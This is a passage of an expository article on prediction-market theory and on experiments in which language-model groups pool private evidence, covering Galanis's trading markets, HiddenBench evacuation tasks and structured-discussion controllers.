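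**Why threshold functions always work.** Like the announcements in a conversation, prices must eventually stop giving the traders new information. Suppose this happens at a price $p$ strictly between 0 and 1.

1. Over the combinations that are still possible, trader $i$'s bid $b_i$ is the expected value of $f$ given that trader's bit. It follows that the covariance between $b_i$ and $f$ equals the variance of $b_i$.
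2. The price no longer distinguishes between the remaining combinations, so the sum of the bids is constant and has zero covariance with $f$. The variances of the bids therefore add up to zero, which means that each trader bids the same amount whether their bit is 0 or 1.
3. No single bit, then, gives any information about the answer. By Bayes' rule, each bit is equally likely to be 1 when the asset pays and when it doesn't.
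4. The weighted sum must therefore have the same average in both cases. But it reaches the cutoff whenever the asset pays and falls short whenever it doesn't, so the averages can't be equal.

The price must therefore end at 0 or 1, and it can do so only if that is the true value. (For the second step, Feigenbaum and colleagues use a more general theorem by Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page.)

**Every other function fails under some prior.** Each combination of $n$ bits corresponds to a corner of an $n$-dimensional cube (a square when $n = 2$). A function is a weighted threshold function exactly when a flat surface can separate the corners where it equals 1 (the "yes" corners) from those where it equals 0 (the "no" corners). The *convex hull* of a set of corners is the set of all their weighted averages. If no flat surface separates the "yes" corners from the "no" corners, their convex hulls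 share at least one point $x^*$.

We can build a bad prior from this point. The point $x^*$ is an average of yes corners with weights $\lambda_k$, and also an average of no corners with weights $\mu_j$. The prior gives each yes corner a probability of $\lambda_k/2$ and each no corner a probability of $\mu_j/2$, so the asset pays with probability 1/2. Bit $i$ equals 1 with probability $x^*_i$ whether or not the asset pays, so nobody's bit is informative and everyone bids 0.50 forever. For XOR, the yes corners are the ends of one diagonal of a square and the no corners are the ends of the other. The diagonals cross at the center, and the resulting prior makes the two bits independent fair coin flips.

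### A price that moves and then gets stuck

More ordinary questions than XOR can fail too. Suppose a carmaker can ship cars this month if its northern factory has both engines and gearboxes, or if its southern factory has both. Four traders each know whether one of these four supplies has arrived. An extra delivery never hurts, yet this isn't a threshold function. The two northern weights would have to add up to at least the cutoff, and so would the two southern ones, so all four would total at least twice the cutoff. But the two engine weights would have to add up to less than the cutoff, and so would the two gearbox weights, so the same four would total less than twice the cutoff.

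Suppose each supply has arrived with probability 1/2, independently of the others. A trader whose supply has arrived bids 0.625, and one whose supply hasn't bids 0.25. Traders can therefore work out from the first price how many supplies have arrived. If three or four have arrived, the carmaker can ship, and if none or one has, it can't.

If exactly two have arrived, which happens 37.5% of the time, the first price is about 0.44. Six combinations are still possible, and the carmaker can ship in two of them. Each trader can rule out three of the six, but exactly one of the remaining three always allows shipping, so everyone bids 0.33 and the price stays there. The traders together know for certain whether the carmaker can ship, but the price doesn't reveal it. An observer would see the price move and settle much as it would in a market that worked.

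### How many rounds it takes

A trader's bid can take only two values in any round, one for each value of the trader's bit, so it has the form $h_i+d_ix_i$. Everyone can work out $h_i$ and $d_i$ from the prior and the earlier prices. The price is therefore

$$p=\frac1n\sum_i(h_i+d_ix_i),$$

which gives the traders a linear equation in the bits. In the carmaker example, the first equation is $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4=2$. The combinations that satisfy such an equation lie on a flat slice through the cube. If the price rules out anything at all, those that remain lie in a space with at least one dimension fewer. Since the cube has $n$ dimensions, Feigenbaum and colleagues conclude that a threshold asset reaches its true value within $n$ rounds.

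They also show that some markets need at least half that many rounds. Suppose $2n$ traders each hold one digit of two $n$-digit binary numbers, and the asset pays if adding the numbers produces a carry out of the top place. This is a threshold function, because it only asks whether the sum is large enough. Now choose a prior that hides the lower digits:

- If the lower places produce a carry, the top two digits are both 0 half the time. The other three combinations have a probability of 1/6 each.
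- If the lower places don't produce a carry, the top two digits are both 1 half the time, and the other three combinations again have a probability of 1/6 each.

The final carry then has probability 1/2 whatever the lower digits are, so every trader who holds a lower digit bids 0.50. The first price reveals only the top digits. If they differ, the final carry equals the carry from below, and the same problem remains with one fewer place. If the prior follows the same pattern in every place, the market can take $n$ rounds.

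Such long runs are rare, because the top digits differ only a third of the time. With ten places, the slowest case has a probability of about 1 in 20,000. The example is therefore consistent with Aaronson's bound on the length of conversations, which doesn't depend on the number of bits but allows a small share of exceptions.

A more practical difficulty is that traders need to read the price exactly. In a market of 1,000 traders, a trader who raises a bid from 0.50 to 1 moves the average bid by only 0.0005. Feigenbaum and colleagues left open what a market can compute if the price is noisy.

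### Why would anyone trade?

In this model everyone trades in every round and always bids honestly. Real traders can stay out, and the *no-trade theorem*, which Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey published in 1982, suggests that they often should. One trader's eagerness to sell is evidence about what that trader knows, and a buyer should take it into account. Suppose Alice and Bob are considering a bet against each other, and it is common knowledge that both want it because both expect to win. By the same averaging argument that proves Aumann's theorem, each must then have a positive expected gain over the same set of possible states. This is impossible, because whatever one wins the other loses.

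The theorem assumes a common prior and traders who want only to profit from their information. Trade can resume if somebody brings money to the market for another reason. Some people want to insure against a risk, some trade carelessly, and a sponsor may pay for a forecast.

In 2003 Robin Hanson proposed the *market scoring rule* as a way for a sponsor to pay traders. The sponsor posts an initial price, which anyone can replace. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of the price they set minus the score of the price they replaced. The scoring rule must be strictly *proper*, meaning that a trader's expected score is highest only when the price equals the trader's own probability.

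Under the logarithmic version, the score is $b\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the price gave to what actually happened and $b$ sets the size of the payments. Traders don't need to see any of this, because the sponsor can offer ordinary shares. If traders have bought $q_Y$ shares that pay $1 for yes and $q_N$ shares that pay $1 for no, the price of a yes share is

$$\frac{e^{q_Y/b}}{e^{q_Y/b}+e^{q_N/b}}.$$

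Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, used this formula with $b=100$ for a trading experiment with language models.

Suppose $b=100$, the price is 0.50, and Alice believes the probability is 80%. Each share she buys raises the price of the next. She should keep buying until the price reaches 0.80, because after that she would pay more than she thinks a share is worth. This takes 138.6 shares and costs her $91.63. If the answer is yes, she makes a profit of $47.00, which is $100\ln(0.8/0.5)$. If it is no, she loses the $91.63. Based on her 80% estimate, her expected profit is $19.27.

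If Bob then learns that the answer is yes and moves the price from 0.80 to 0.99, he earns $21.31. The sponsor pays the two of them $68.31 in total. A sponsor who starts this market at 0.50 can lose at most $100\ln2$, or $69.31, however many people trade and whatever the outcome.

### Traders who think ahead

Under the scoring rule, a trader who considers only the current trade does best by being honest. A trader who expects to trade again might do better by hiding information for a while. In the two-coin market, if Alice revealed her coin, Bob would know the answer and collect the $69, while she would earn nothing.

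Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, showed that for a large class of assets such tactics can delay the answer but can't prevent it. The result also covers evidence of any kind, not just single bits, and assets that can pay any amounts. An asset is *non-separable* if there is some prior and some value $v$ such that:

- every trader's expected value for the asset is $v$ in every state that the prior allows, and
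- in at least one of those states, the asset is actually worth something other than $v$.

Otherwise the asset is *separable*, and its price converges to the pooled answer in every equilibrium, that is, whenever no trader could gain by switching strategies. If an asset is not separable, some prior has an equilibrium in which every trader repeats $v$ forever.

The argument that separable assets work uses an imaginary outsider who watches every trade and knows the traders' strategies. The outsider's probabilities must converge, because they are bounded and an ideal reasoner can't predict the direction of its own next revision. Suppose they converge while the asset's value is still uncertain. By separability, some trader must then have a chance of seeing evidence that the price is wrong. This trader could profit by correcting the price, and the expected profit wouldn't shrink towards zero over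 time. A trader who never took this profit wouldn't be playing the best strategy, so the market can't be in equilibrium.

For yes/no assets and traders who each hold one bit, the separable assets are exactly the weighted threshold functions. Ostrovsky also identifies some broader families of separable assets: those whose value is the lowest, highest or median of the traders' signals, those whose value rises with a sum of numbers that each depend on one trader's evidence, and those that pay $1 in only one state of the world.

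*Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) concludes that when these markets fail to pool information in equilibrium, the cause is limits on what traders can express rather than strategic behaviour. This is right in theory, but the theorem concerns where the price ends up after unlimited trading. A real market may close while its traders are still hiding what they know.

### Rare priors and extra assets

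The theorems require a market to succeed under every prior, so one bad prior is enough for an asset to fail. The bad prior for XOR is very specific. Suppose both coins land heads 60% of the time. Alice and Bob each bid 0.40 if they see heads and 0.60 if they see tails. The price is 0.40 if both coins show heads, 0.60 if both show tails and 0.50 if they differ, so everyone knows the answer after one round. Ueda (2020), in *Common knowledge equilibrium of Boolean securities in distributed information market*, proves that this works for XOR of any number of independent bits with the same bias. Ostrovsky also notes that under almost any prior, even non-separable assets reach their true value under a market scoring rule, at least if traders don't randomise their strategies.

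These results are weaker in practice because they can depend on very small price differences. If the coins land heads 50.1% of the time, the three possible prices are 0.499, 0.500 and 0.501, which are identical when rounded to the nearest cent. Under the logarithmic rule with $b=100$, Alice could expect to earn only about a fiftieth of a cent by moving the price from 0.500 to 0.499, so even a tiny fee would stop her.

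The carmaker's market is also harder to fix than XOR. If every supply has the same probability of having arrived, whether 60% or any other value, the first price still reveals only the number of deliveries, and the price still gets stuck at 0.33 when there are two. Traders might well give all the supplies the same probability unless they have some reason to think the supplies differ.

A sponsor can do more by adding assets. *Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan, 2012) gives the example of a market on whether a candidate will become president. One trader knows whether the candidate will win the Iowa caucus. The other, an analyst, knows whether winning or losing Iowa leads to the presidency, but not whether the candidate will win there. Both value the asset at 50 cents, as in the two-coin example. If the sponsor adds an asset on Iowa, the first trader moves its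 price to 0 or 1, and the analyst can then work out whether the candidate will become president.

An asset for each bit solves the problem in the same way. With two coins, a pair of threshold assets would also work, one that pays if at least one coin shows heads and one that pays if both do. The coins differ exactly when the first asset pays and the second doesn't. A single asset can be enough if it pays $1 for heads on the first coin plus $2 for heads on the second. Its value is a weighted sum of the traders' signals, so it is separable, and the final price of $0, $1, $2 or $3 reveals both coins.

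All these designs require the sponsor to know who might know what. Chen and colleagues prove that a sponsor without this knowledge may need nearly half as many assets as there are possible states, even to answer one yes/no question. For example, the sponsor would need at least 511 assets to be sure of learning whether an odd number of ten bits equal 1.

### Traders who distrust their own probabilities

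So far every trader has had a single prior, but people may consider several priors reasonable for unfamiliar events. *Ambiguity-averse* traders judge each trade by the one that makes it look worst. *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity* (Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis, 2024) shows that this can freeze the price of a separable asset.

One example has three possible outcomes: Britain votes for Brexit, Britain votes against it, or the government cancels the referendum. An asset pays 1 if Britain votes for Brexit. The first trader knows whether the government has cancelled the referendum, and the second knows whether Britain has voted against Brexit. If Britain has voted for Brexit, neither trader can be sure of it alone, but they can by combining what they know.

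The market works if the traders use a single prior that gives all three outcomes some chance. The first trader sets a price above 0, the second infers that the referendum took place, and the price goes to 1. It can fail if the traders also consider a prior under which Brexit is impossible. If the initial price is 0 and the market penalises each price by its squared error, a first trader who raises the price to $y$ faces a loss of $y^2$ under this worst-case prior, so the safest choice is to leave the price at 0. But the first trader would also have left it there if the government had cancelled the referendum, so the second trader learns nothing and leaves the price at 0 too.

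Any initial price above 0 would have led the traders to the truth, so a sponsor who knows nothing about the outcome can accidentally determine whether the market works by setting the initial price. Galanis and colleagues show that the price can freeze even if the priors differ only slightly, and also when every prior gives every outcome some chance.

An asset is *strongly separable* if its price can't get stuck in this way. With ambiguity-averse traders, these are provably the only assets whose prices always reach their true value. An asset that pays if the referendum takes place is one example, because the first trader knows what it is worth and can trade without risk. More generally, an asset is strongly separable if somebody knows its value at every stage of trading. But this is a demanding condition for a market meant to discover what nobody knows alone. No asset is strongly separable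 under every distribution of information among traders, whereas an asset that pays in just one state is separable under all of them.

In a laboratory experiment with human traders, Galanis and colleagues found that imprecise probabilities made prices significantly less accurate for separable assets but not for strongly separable ones. They also mention a prediction market that gave Brexit only a 15% chance when it closed, although the polls were nearly even. Ambiguity aversion might explain this, but so might many other factors.

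### Who pays for the research?

Traders in these models get their evidence for free. In 1980 Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that prices can't be perfectly informative when evidence is costly. If prices already reflected everything that anyone could find out, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would do any, and prices would have no research to reflect. Prices must therefore leave traders enough profit to pay for their research.

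A market scoring rule makes the budget explicit. In the example with $b=100$, the sponsor never pays out more than $69.31, so traders as a group can't recover more than that in research costs, however valuable the answer is.

The trader who pays for evidence may not be the one who profits from it. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) gives an example in which an asset is worth 0, 1, 2 or 3, and two traders are stuck at a price of 1.5. One buys weak evidence and moves the price to 1.2. The other infers the exact state from this move, takes the price to 0 and earns a profit without paying for anything.

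However, this free-riding also makes the market accurate. The first trader bought only weak evidence, but it was enough to break the deadlock and reveal what both traders already knew. In a similar example, Galanis and Mikhalishchev compare the market with a poll that averages the traders' separate estimates. As evidence gets cheaper, the poll improves gradually, while the market becomes perfectly accurate as soon as one trader finds a little evidence worth buying. They prove that if an asset pays a different amount in every state, cheap enough evidence always leads the market to the truth, whatever the traders know at the start.

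XOR is again an exception, because for some priors its price can stay stuck if evidence costs anything at all. But the harm is limited when evidence is cheap. If the market penalises squared errors and the price is $p$, someone who buys proof of the answer gains $p(1-p)$ on average, before paying for it. If proof costs 0.01, the price can stay stuck only below about 1% or above about 99%, where it is nearly always close to the truth.

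### Traders who hold the same bit

Feigenbaum and colleagues' theorem still holds if several traders know each bit, as long as everyone knows how many traders know it. In the extreme case, all the traders know the same bit. If the question depends only on that bit, every trader knows the answer before the market opens. If it depends on anything else, the first price equals the expected value given that bit and never changes. This price is the pooled answer, which any one trader would also have given alone.

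Suppose an asset pays if two coins differ, and a thousand traders have all seen only the first coin. The price stays at 0.50. It would also stay at 0.50 if half of them had seen the second coin instead, so the price alone doesn't show whether the traders collectively have enough information to work out the answer. In the mixed market, adding an asset on one of the coins would let them work it out. No added asset can help when everyone has seen the same coin, because nobody knows how the other one landed. Copies of one language model that have read the same documents are close to the market where everyone has seen the same coin.

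The traders in these examples know that their evidence is the same. When traders don't know this, trading can make the price less accurate than any one trader's estimate. Suppose ten traders have all read the same report, which correctly supports a probability of 0.70, but each believes that the others have read independent reports. The first trader moves the price from 0.50 to 0.70, and each of the others counts the report again, so the price reaches 0.9998 after the tenth trade.

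With $b=100$, the ten traders together win $69 if the event happens, but lose about $778 in the 30% of cases where it doesn't. The theorems don't rule this out, because they assume that the shared prior correctly describes how the traders' evidence overlaps. There is still an incentive to correct the mistake, since someone who knew that all ten had read the same report could expect to earn about $193 by moving the price back to 0.70.

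## Experiments that give each model a private piece of the answer

To test whether models can pool evidence, researchers invent the evidence and put a different piece of it in each model's prompt, because copies of a model given the same documents have nothing to pool. The pieces concern made-up companies, towns and job applicants, so no model can fill in the missing ones from its training data. If a group reliably gives answers that no member's own piece supports, its members must have combined their evidence.

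*Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why models' predictions may differ. Copies of one model may have seen different information, or different models may interpret the same information differently. Experiments that give each model a private piece of the answer create the first kind of difference. They can use identical copies of one model, so success doesn't require models with different training.

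### Three traders, three signals

Galanis tested whether language models can learn from one another's trades, using the scoring-rule market described earlier. Three models take turns, always in the same order, betting on whether a company's profits will exceed 1 million next quarter. The answer depends on three yes/no signals, such as whether sales in country A will exceed 1 million. Each signal is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the others. All three models are told how the signals determine the answer and which model sees which signals, but not what the others saw.

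The experiment used four versions of this market. The fifth column gives the prices that would follow if each trader in turn moved the price to their own probability and everyone knew that traders did this.

| Version | Each trader sees | Asset pays if | True signals | Prices with ideal traders | Median final price of the correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | their own signal | at least two are yes | yes, yes, yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | about 1 |
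| Medium | their own signal | all three are yes | yes, yes, no | 0.25, 0.50, 0 | about 1 |
| Hard | their own signal | all three are yes | yes, yes, yes | 0.25, 0.50, 1 | 0.73 |
| Very hard | the other two signals | exactly two are yes | yes, yes, yes | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |

In the easy version, the first trader sees a yes. The answer is yes if at least one of the other two signals is also a yes, which has a probability of 75%, so the trader moves the price to 0.75. After a no, the price would have been 0.25, so the second trader can infer the first signal from the price. The second trader also sees a yes and, because two are enough, moves the price to 1.

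The hard version requires the third trader to interpret two earlier trades. In the medium version, the third trader holds a "no" and so knows the answer before the market opens, which means the market can succeed without any trader inferring anything from the others' trades.

### The reasoning in the hardest version

The very hard version has three signals, A, B and C. Each trader sees two of them, both yes, so the answer depends on the one that the trader can't see.

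1. The first trader sees that B and C are yes, and sets the price at 0.50. If both had been no, the asset could not have paid, and the price would have gone to 0. Everyone now knows that B and C aren't both no.
2. The second trader sees that A and C are yes, and leaves the price at 0.50. If C had been no, this trader would have known from the first step that B was yes. The price would then have gone to 1 if A was yes, or to 0 if A was no. Since it didn't move, everyone now knows that C is yes.
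3. The third trader sees that A and B are yes and knows that C is too. All three are yes, so the asset pays nothing, and the price goes to 0.

The decisive information comes from a trade that leaves the price unchanged. To use it, the third trader has to work out what the second trader would have done in a different situation, given what it had learned from the first trader.

This is a version of a well-known puzzle about three girls in red hats, who can see each other's hats but not their own. A teacher announces that at least one hat is red. The first girl says she doesn't know the colour of her hat, then the second says the same, and from this the third can work out that hers is red. When Galanis asked the models about the puzzle separately, they described it fairly accurately, but none of them connected it to the task in their messages as traders.

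Theory predicts that this market should work, because the asset is separable. To see why, give each trader a score of −1 for seeing two yeses, +4 for seeing one yes and one no, and −10 for seeing two noes. The total depends on how many signals are yes:

| Signals that are yes | Total score | Asset pays? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | no |
| 2 | 7 | yes |
| 1 | −2 | no |
| 0 | −30 | no |

The total is positive exactly when the asset pays, so the price can't get stuck, for the same reason as with weighted threshold functions. But this prediction assumes that traders reason perfectly and expect each other to do the same.

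### What the models did

Galanis formed twelve teams. Eight consisted of three copies of one model: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Qwen3 8B, Claude Haiku 3.5 or Gemma 3 4B. On an index that combines ten sets of capability tests, these models scored from 46 for Gemini 3 Flash down to 7 for Gemma. The four mixed teams, in trading order, were:

- Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini
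- Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen3 8B
- Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3.5
- Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 8B and Claude Haiku 3.5

The first wave, in January 2026, had 1,772 markets. They varied in length (three, six or nine rounds), in starting price, in whether traders could post public comments, and in whether the prompt told traders to maximise profit from the current round or from all rounds.

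The median prices show that traders pooled information in the easy version. A trader who ignored the others would have stopped at 0.75, but the typical market came close to 1. In the very hard version, the typical market ended at 0.50, the same price a trader who ignored the others would have set.

The average market did much worse than the typical one. Traders lost an average of £46 each from a stake of £1,000, whereas perfect pooling would have earned them £25 each. Under this scoring rule, the traders' total profit depends only on the starting price, the final price and the answer, so the average loss means that traders lost more in the markets that ended up confidently wrong than they gained in the accurate ones.

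Public comments, longer markets and instructions to think ahead each made no detectable difference to accuracy. The starting price had no clear effect on average, although it affected the worst markets in the very hard version. Galanis also ran 1,728 more markets in which the models first read a summary of the earlier results, but this didn't help either. The experiment could have detected quite small effects of comments on average accuracy, but it could easily have missed an effect of instructions to think ahead in the hard version.

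Comments made no difference, even though a single honest and believable one would settle the question in the very hard version. Each trader there lacks only one signal, and both of the others have seen it. But traders have a reason to withhold information, because they profit from what the others don't know. Their private notes averaged 83.5 words and their public comments only 40, and the models that had read about earlier results concealed more.

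The models didn't conceal their signals very cleverly. A market could last three, six or nine rounds, and the models were more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9 even when they knew the market would last nine. The first and second traders revealed little or nothing extra on their own last turns, when they had nothing to lose by being honest.

Mixing models brought little benefit. Teams with higher average scores on the capability index made smaller errors on average, mainly because fewer of their markets ended up confidently wrong. A wider spread of scores within a team had no detectable effect on the average or typical error, and was associated with smaller errors only in the worst-priced markets. Even that result might depend on which model traded last, because there were only four mixed teams and each traded in a fixed order. The spread also measures differences in ability, and models that differ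 in ability don't necessarily make different mistakes.

### Newer traders

In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with three single-model teams (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and one mixed team. The table shows how often the final price was within 0.1 of the truth.

| Version | January, all 12 teams | January, four highest-scoring teams | April, newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
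| Easy | 68.5% | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 69.3% | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 44.0% | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 18.7% | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The perfect score in the medium version is the weakest evidence of pooling, since the last trader already knew the answer. The gains in the easy and hard versions are better evidence of progress, but the newer models still failed about half the time in the hard version.

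In the very hard version, most of the newer models' markets failed by ending near 0.50. The share that did so rose from 37.6% to 66.0%, while the share that ended within 0.1 of the wrong answer fell from 30.3% to 10.4%. Someone relying on the price would be misled less often, but would usually learn nothing from it.

### Evacuating a town

Traders know that the others have different evidence, and they have a reason to hide their own. In many other groups, such as committees, everyone may want the right answer but not realise that each member knows something the others don't. Psychologists have studied such groups since the 1980s using *hidden profiles*, tasks in which the facts everyone has point to a wrong option, but the members' private facts, when combined, point to the right one.

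Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted this design for language models. The result is HiddenBench, the benchmark mentioned at the start. In one of its tasks, four members must choose where to evacuate people. They all know these facts:

- West City is across a bridge over the river, and its hotels are ready with supplies.
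- East Town is at the end of a tunnel, and it offers shelter and volunteers.
- North Hill has a usable school that lacks privacy. A driveway and walking trails lead there, but a mudslide has blocked the trails.

Each member also has one private fact:

1. The river is just below the level of the bridge.
2. A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
3. A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
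4. A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The shared facts make North Hill look like the worst choice. But the first two private facts together mean that the bridge is about to flood, and the other two suggest that fire has closed the tunnel, so the driveway to North Hill is the only safe way out. Within each pair, neither fact alone rules out a route, so the facts are complements, like the two coins. A vote before any discussion would almost certainly choose the wrong place.

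HiddenBench has 65 such tasks. Li and colleagues wrote three, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They tested 15 models from four families by grouping copies of the same model and comparing each group with a single copy that had all the facts. They also gave three of the tasks to groups of people.

| Who answered | Split facts, before discussion | Split facts, after discussion | All facts |
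|---|---|---|---|
| 15 models, 65 tasks | 8% to 22% | 30.1% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65 tasks | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |
| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, the same three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

After discussion, the average group did about as well as random guessing, which would be right a third of the time with three options. People were less accurate than GPT-4.1 when given all the facts, but they were better at pooling facts split among them. Discussion closed 54% of the gap between their split-facts and all-facts scores, compared with 31% for GPT-4.1.

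These tasks are harder than most group decisions. Li and colleagues kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 was right at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only one member's share. This guarantees low scores before discussion but not after it, because the selection didn't involve any discussion.

### Why the facts stay hidden

The groups could have failed because the members didn't share their private facts, or because they shared them but still drew the wrong conclusion. To find out which, Li and colleagues made every member reveal all its facts in the first round. The models could use the facts once they had them. On a subset of 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%.

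Private facts come up less often partly because fewer members can mention them. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact that only one member knows comes up 30% of the time, while a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time. Repetition can also make the shared facts seem more important. The models also tended to agree too soon. In the weaker groups, members settled on East Town before the private facts came out. Members of the stronger groups pointed out what was new to them and asked for more.

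Telling the members that their information might differ raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the three hand-written tasks only from 23.3% to 36.7%. Asking them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Longer discussions didn't reliably help. Accuracy fell to 13.3% when Li and colleagues extended them from 15 rounds to 20.

Making one of the four members argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Forced disagreement can therefore greatly reduce the accuracy of a group that was already doing well.

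Larger groups seemed to pool information less well. With GPT-4.1, discussion added 35 percentage points in groups of three but less than one point in groups of seven. We would expect some decline, since more models have to share their facts. If each private fact has an 80% chance of being shared, all four facts are shared 41% of the time, and all seven only 21% of the time. But the trend is uneven, with groups of six doing better than groups of five, and there were only five tasks for each of the larger sizes.

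### Better rules for discussion

Li and colleagues found a procedure that worked much better than open discussion. For two rounds, each member shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, each member summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty.

| Model | Open discussion | Structured discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 80.0% |
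| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.3% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.3% | 74.3% |

The members are never told that their facts differ. The procedure probably works because the shared facts favour the wrong option, so a member asked for a reason against that option has to use private evidence. It might help less when the shared facts don't favour one option so clearly.

A more flexible approach is to decide at each step who should speak and what they should be asked. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, had every member report a probability for each option after each message. Their controller then calculates how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, whether the last message added new evidence, and whether the group has become confident without good reason. It chooses between four requests:

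- **Challenge:** look for evidence against the leading answer.
- **Clarify:** explain the reason for a disagreement.
- **Seek evidence:** share a relevant fact that nobody has mentioned.
- **Route:** bring in a member who has said little.

The first two requests go to the member whose probabilities differ most from the group's, and the last two go to the member who has spoken least. Before acting, the system tries the possible requests in separate copies of the discussion and scores the results. If the controller's choice scores much worse than the best alternative, the system replaces that choice.

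On HiddenBench, a controller with simple fixed rules averaged 83% across 12 models, compared with 26% when members spoke in a fixed order. The same rules without the method's statistical check averaged 82%, so the check doesn't explain the gain. The check provides a statistical guarantee that limits how far the controller's choice in a given round is likely to fall short of the best available request, as measured by the system's own score. The guarantee doesn't cover a whole discussion or the accuracy of the final answer.

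### Models released since mid-2026

Recent models still have trouble with these tasks. In Babu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 95.4% of HiddenBench tasks when it had all the facts, but only 43.1% when its copies had to pool them in a fixed speaking order. With the rule-based controller, it solved every task.

In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied why some groups recover from a wrong majority and others don't. They ran nine models in August and September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8. In their main task, a hiring panel of five must choose the candidate with more positive findings. Everyone reads a briefing with three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. A typical member also has private notes with one finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger.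 This member sees four findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger, but five such members together have eight for the weaker and eleven for the stronger.

In each round, members publicly recommend a candidate and may reveal one note. The researchers also asked each member separately for an answer that nobody else would see. They used the difference between public and private answers to estimate three rates:

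- $c$ is how often a member who privately disagrees with the majority publicly goes along with it.
- $a$ is how often a member who goes along also switches privately.
- $\gamma$ is how much more often members who see disagreement switch to the right answer than to the wrong one.

When nearly everyone is wrong, the number of members with the right answer changes each round by a factor of

$$1-ca+(1-c)\gamma.$$

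The right answer can spread only if this factor is above 1, which requires

$$c<\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+a}.$$

For example, if $a=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.6$, the group can recover as long as members hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time.

Discussion helped less in groups further above their limit, as the formula predicts, on both the hiring task and HiddenBench. Telling members to answer honestly reduced the hiding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it.

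Models that reasoned before answering hid their disagreement less often than the others, but they changed their private answers so readily that they were still above their limits. They also mostly revealed notes that supported their own choice, which for a typical member of the hiring panel means the one note in favour of the weaker candidate. GPT-4o-mini, a much older model that doesn't reason first, revealed the decisive evidence more often and gained more from discussion, even though it used that evidence less well. The newer models also gained more from discussion when their reasoning was switched off.

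The formula includes the models' opinions but not their evidence, which limits what it can explain. Mansuri and colleagues found that groups recovered from a wrong majority more often than the formula predicts, and that these recoveries happened when models shared their private notes. Most of the nine models were small or fast versions, so the largest models of late 2026 might do better.

### Two different failures

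The traders in Galanis's markets know that the others have evidence they lack and exactly what it could be, but they fail because they don't work out what the price implies about it. Members of a HiddenBench group can state their facts in plain words and have no reason to hide them. Their groups fail because members don't say what only they know or ask what the others know.

The remedies therefore differ. Structured discussion works on HiddenBench because it brings out facts that the models can already use. In the markets, a similar procedure would have to overcome the traders' incentive to hide their signals, or the models would have to get better at reasoning about each other. Galanis didn't test markets where traders had to reveal their signals honestly, so we don't know how much of the failure that rule would prevent.

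People have both problems. Galanis cites Page and Siemroth (2021), who analysed 664 experimental markets from five studies and found that prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of traders' private information. In experiments based on the hat puzzle, nearly everyone gets the simplest case right, but many fail as the chain of reasoning gets longer. Galanis concludes that the models' limit is close to the human limit of about two steps. This comparison is indirect, because no people traded in the same markets.

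Babu and colleagues cite a 2012 review of 25 years of hidden-profile studies, which found that human groups spent much more time discussing information they shared than information only one member had. They were also much less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. People therefore fail in similar ways to the models in these experiments, but models, unlike people, can easily follow a strict procedure every time.

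### Why not give one model everything?

The evacuation facts would fit in a short paragraph, so the obvious solution is to give them all to one model. When possible, this usually works better than open discussion, as it did on HiddenBench, and no discussion can beat an ideal reasoner who has all the evidence.

Real models aren't ideal reasoners, so a well-run discussion can sometimes do better than a model that has all the facts. In Babu and colleagues' tests, the rule-based controller beat models with all the facts by 13 percentage points on average. But those models answered without discussion, and the controller used far more computation. The advantage was much larger for some of the weakest models. Qwen3-1.7B improved from 26.7% to 64.4%, while Qwen2.5-32B only went from 90.8% to 91.1%. A single strong model with all the facts and the same computation might do just as well.

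In other cases, nobody can put all the evidence in one place. Hospitals may be unable to share patient records, and competing firms may refuse to reveal their data. There may also be too much evidence to share, as when many computers keep detailed logs and only a few lines explain a fault. Someone has to choose which lines to pass on before knowing what the others have found. Long discussions create a similar problem because the participants can't keep everything in memory. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) warns that neither keeping the rarest facts nor keeping the most relevant ones is a safe rule for a group of language models.

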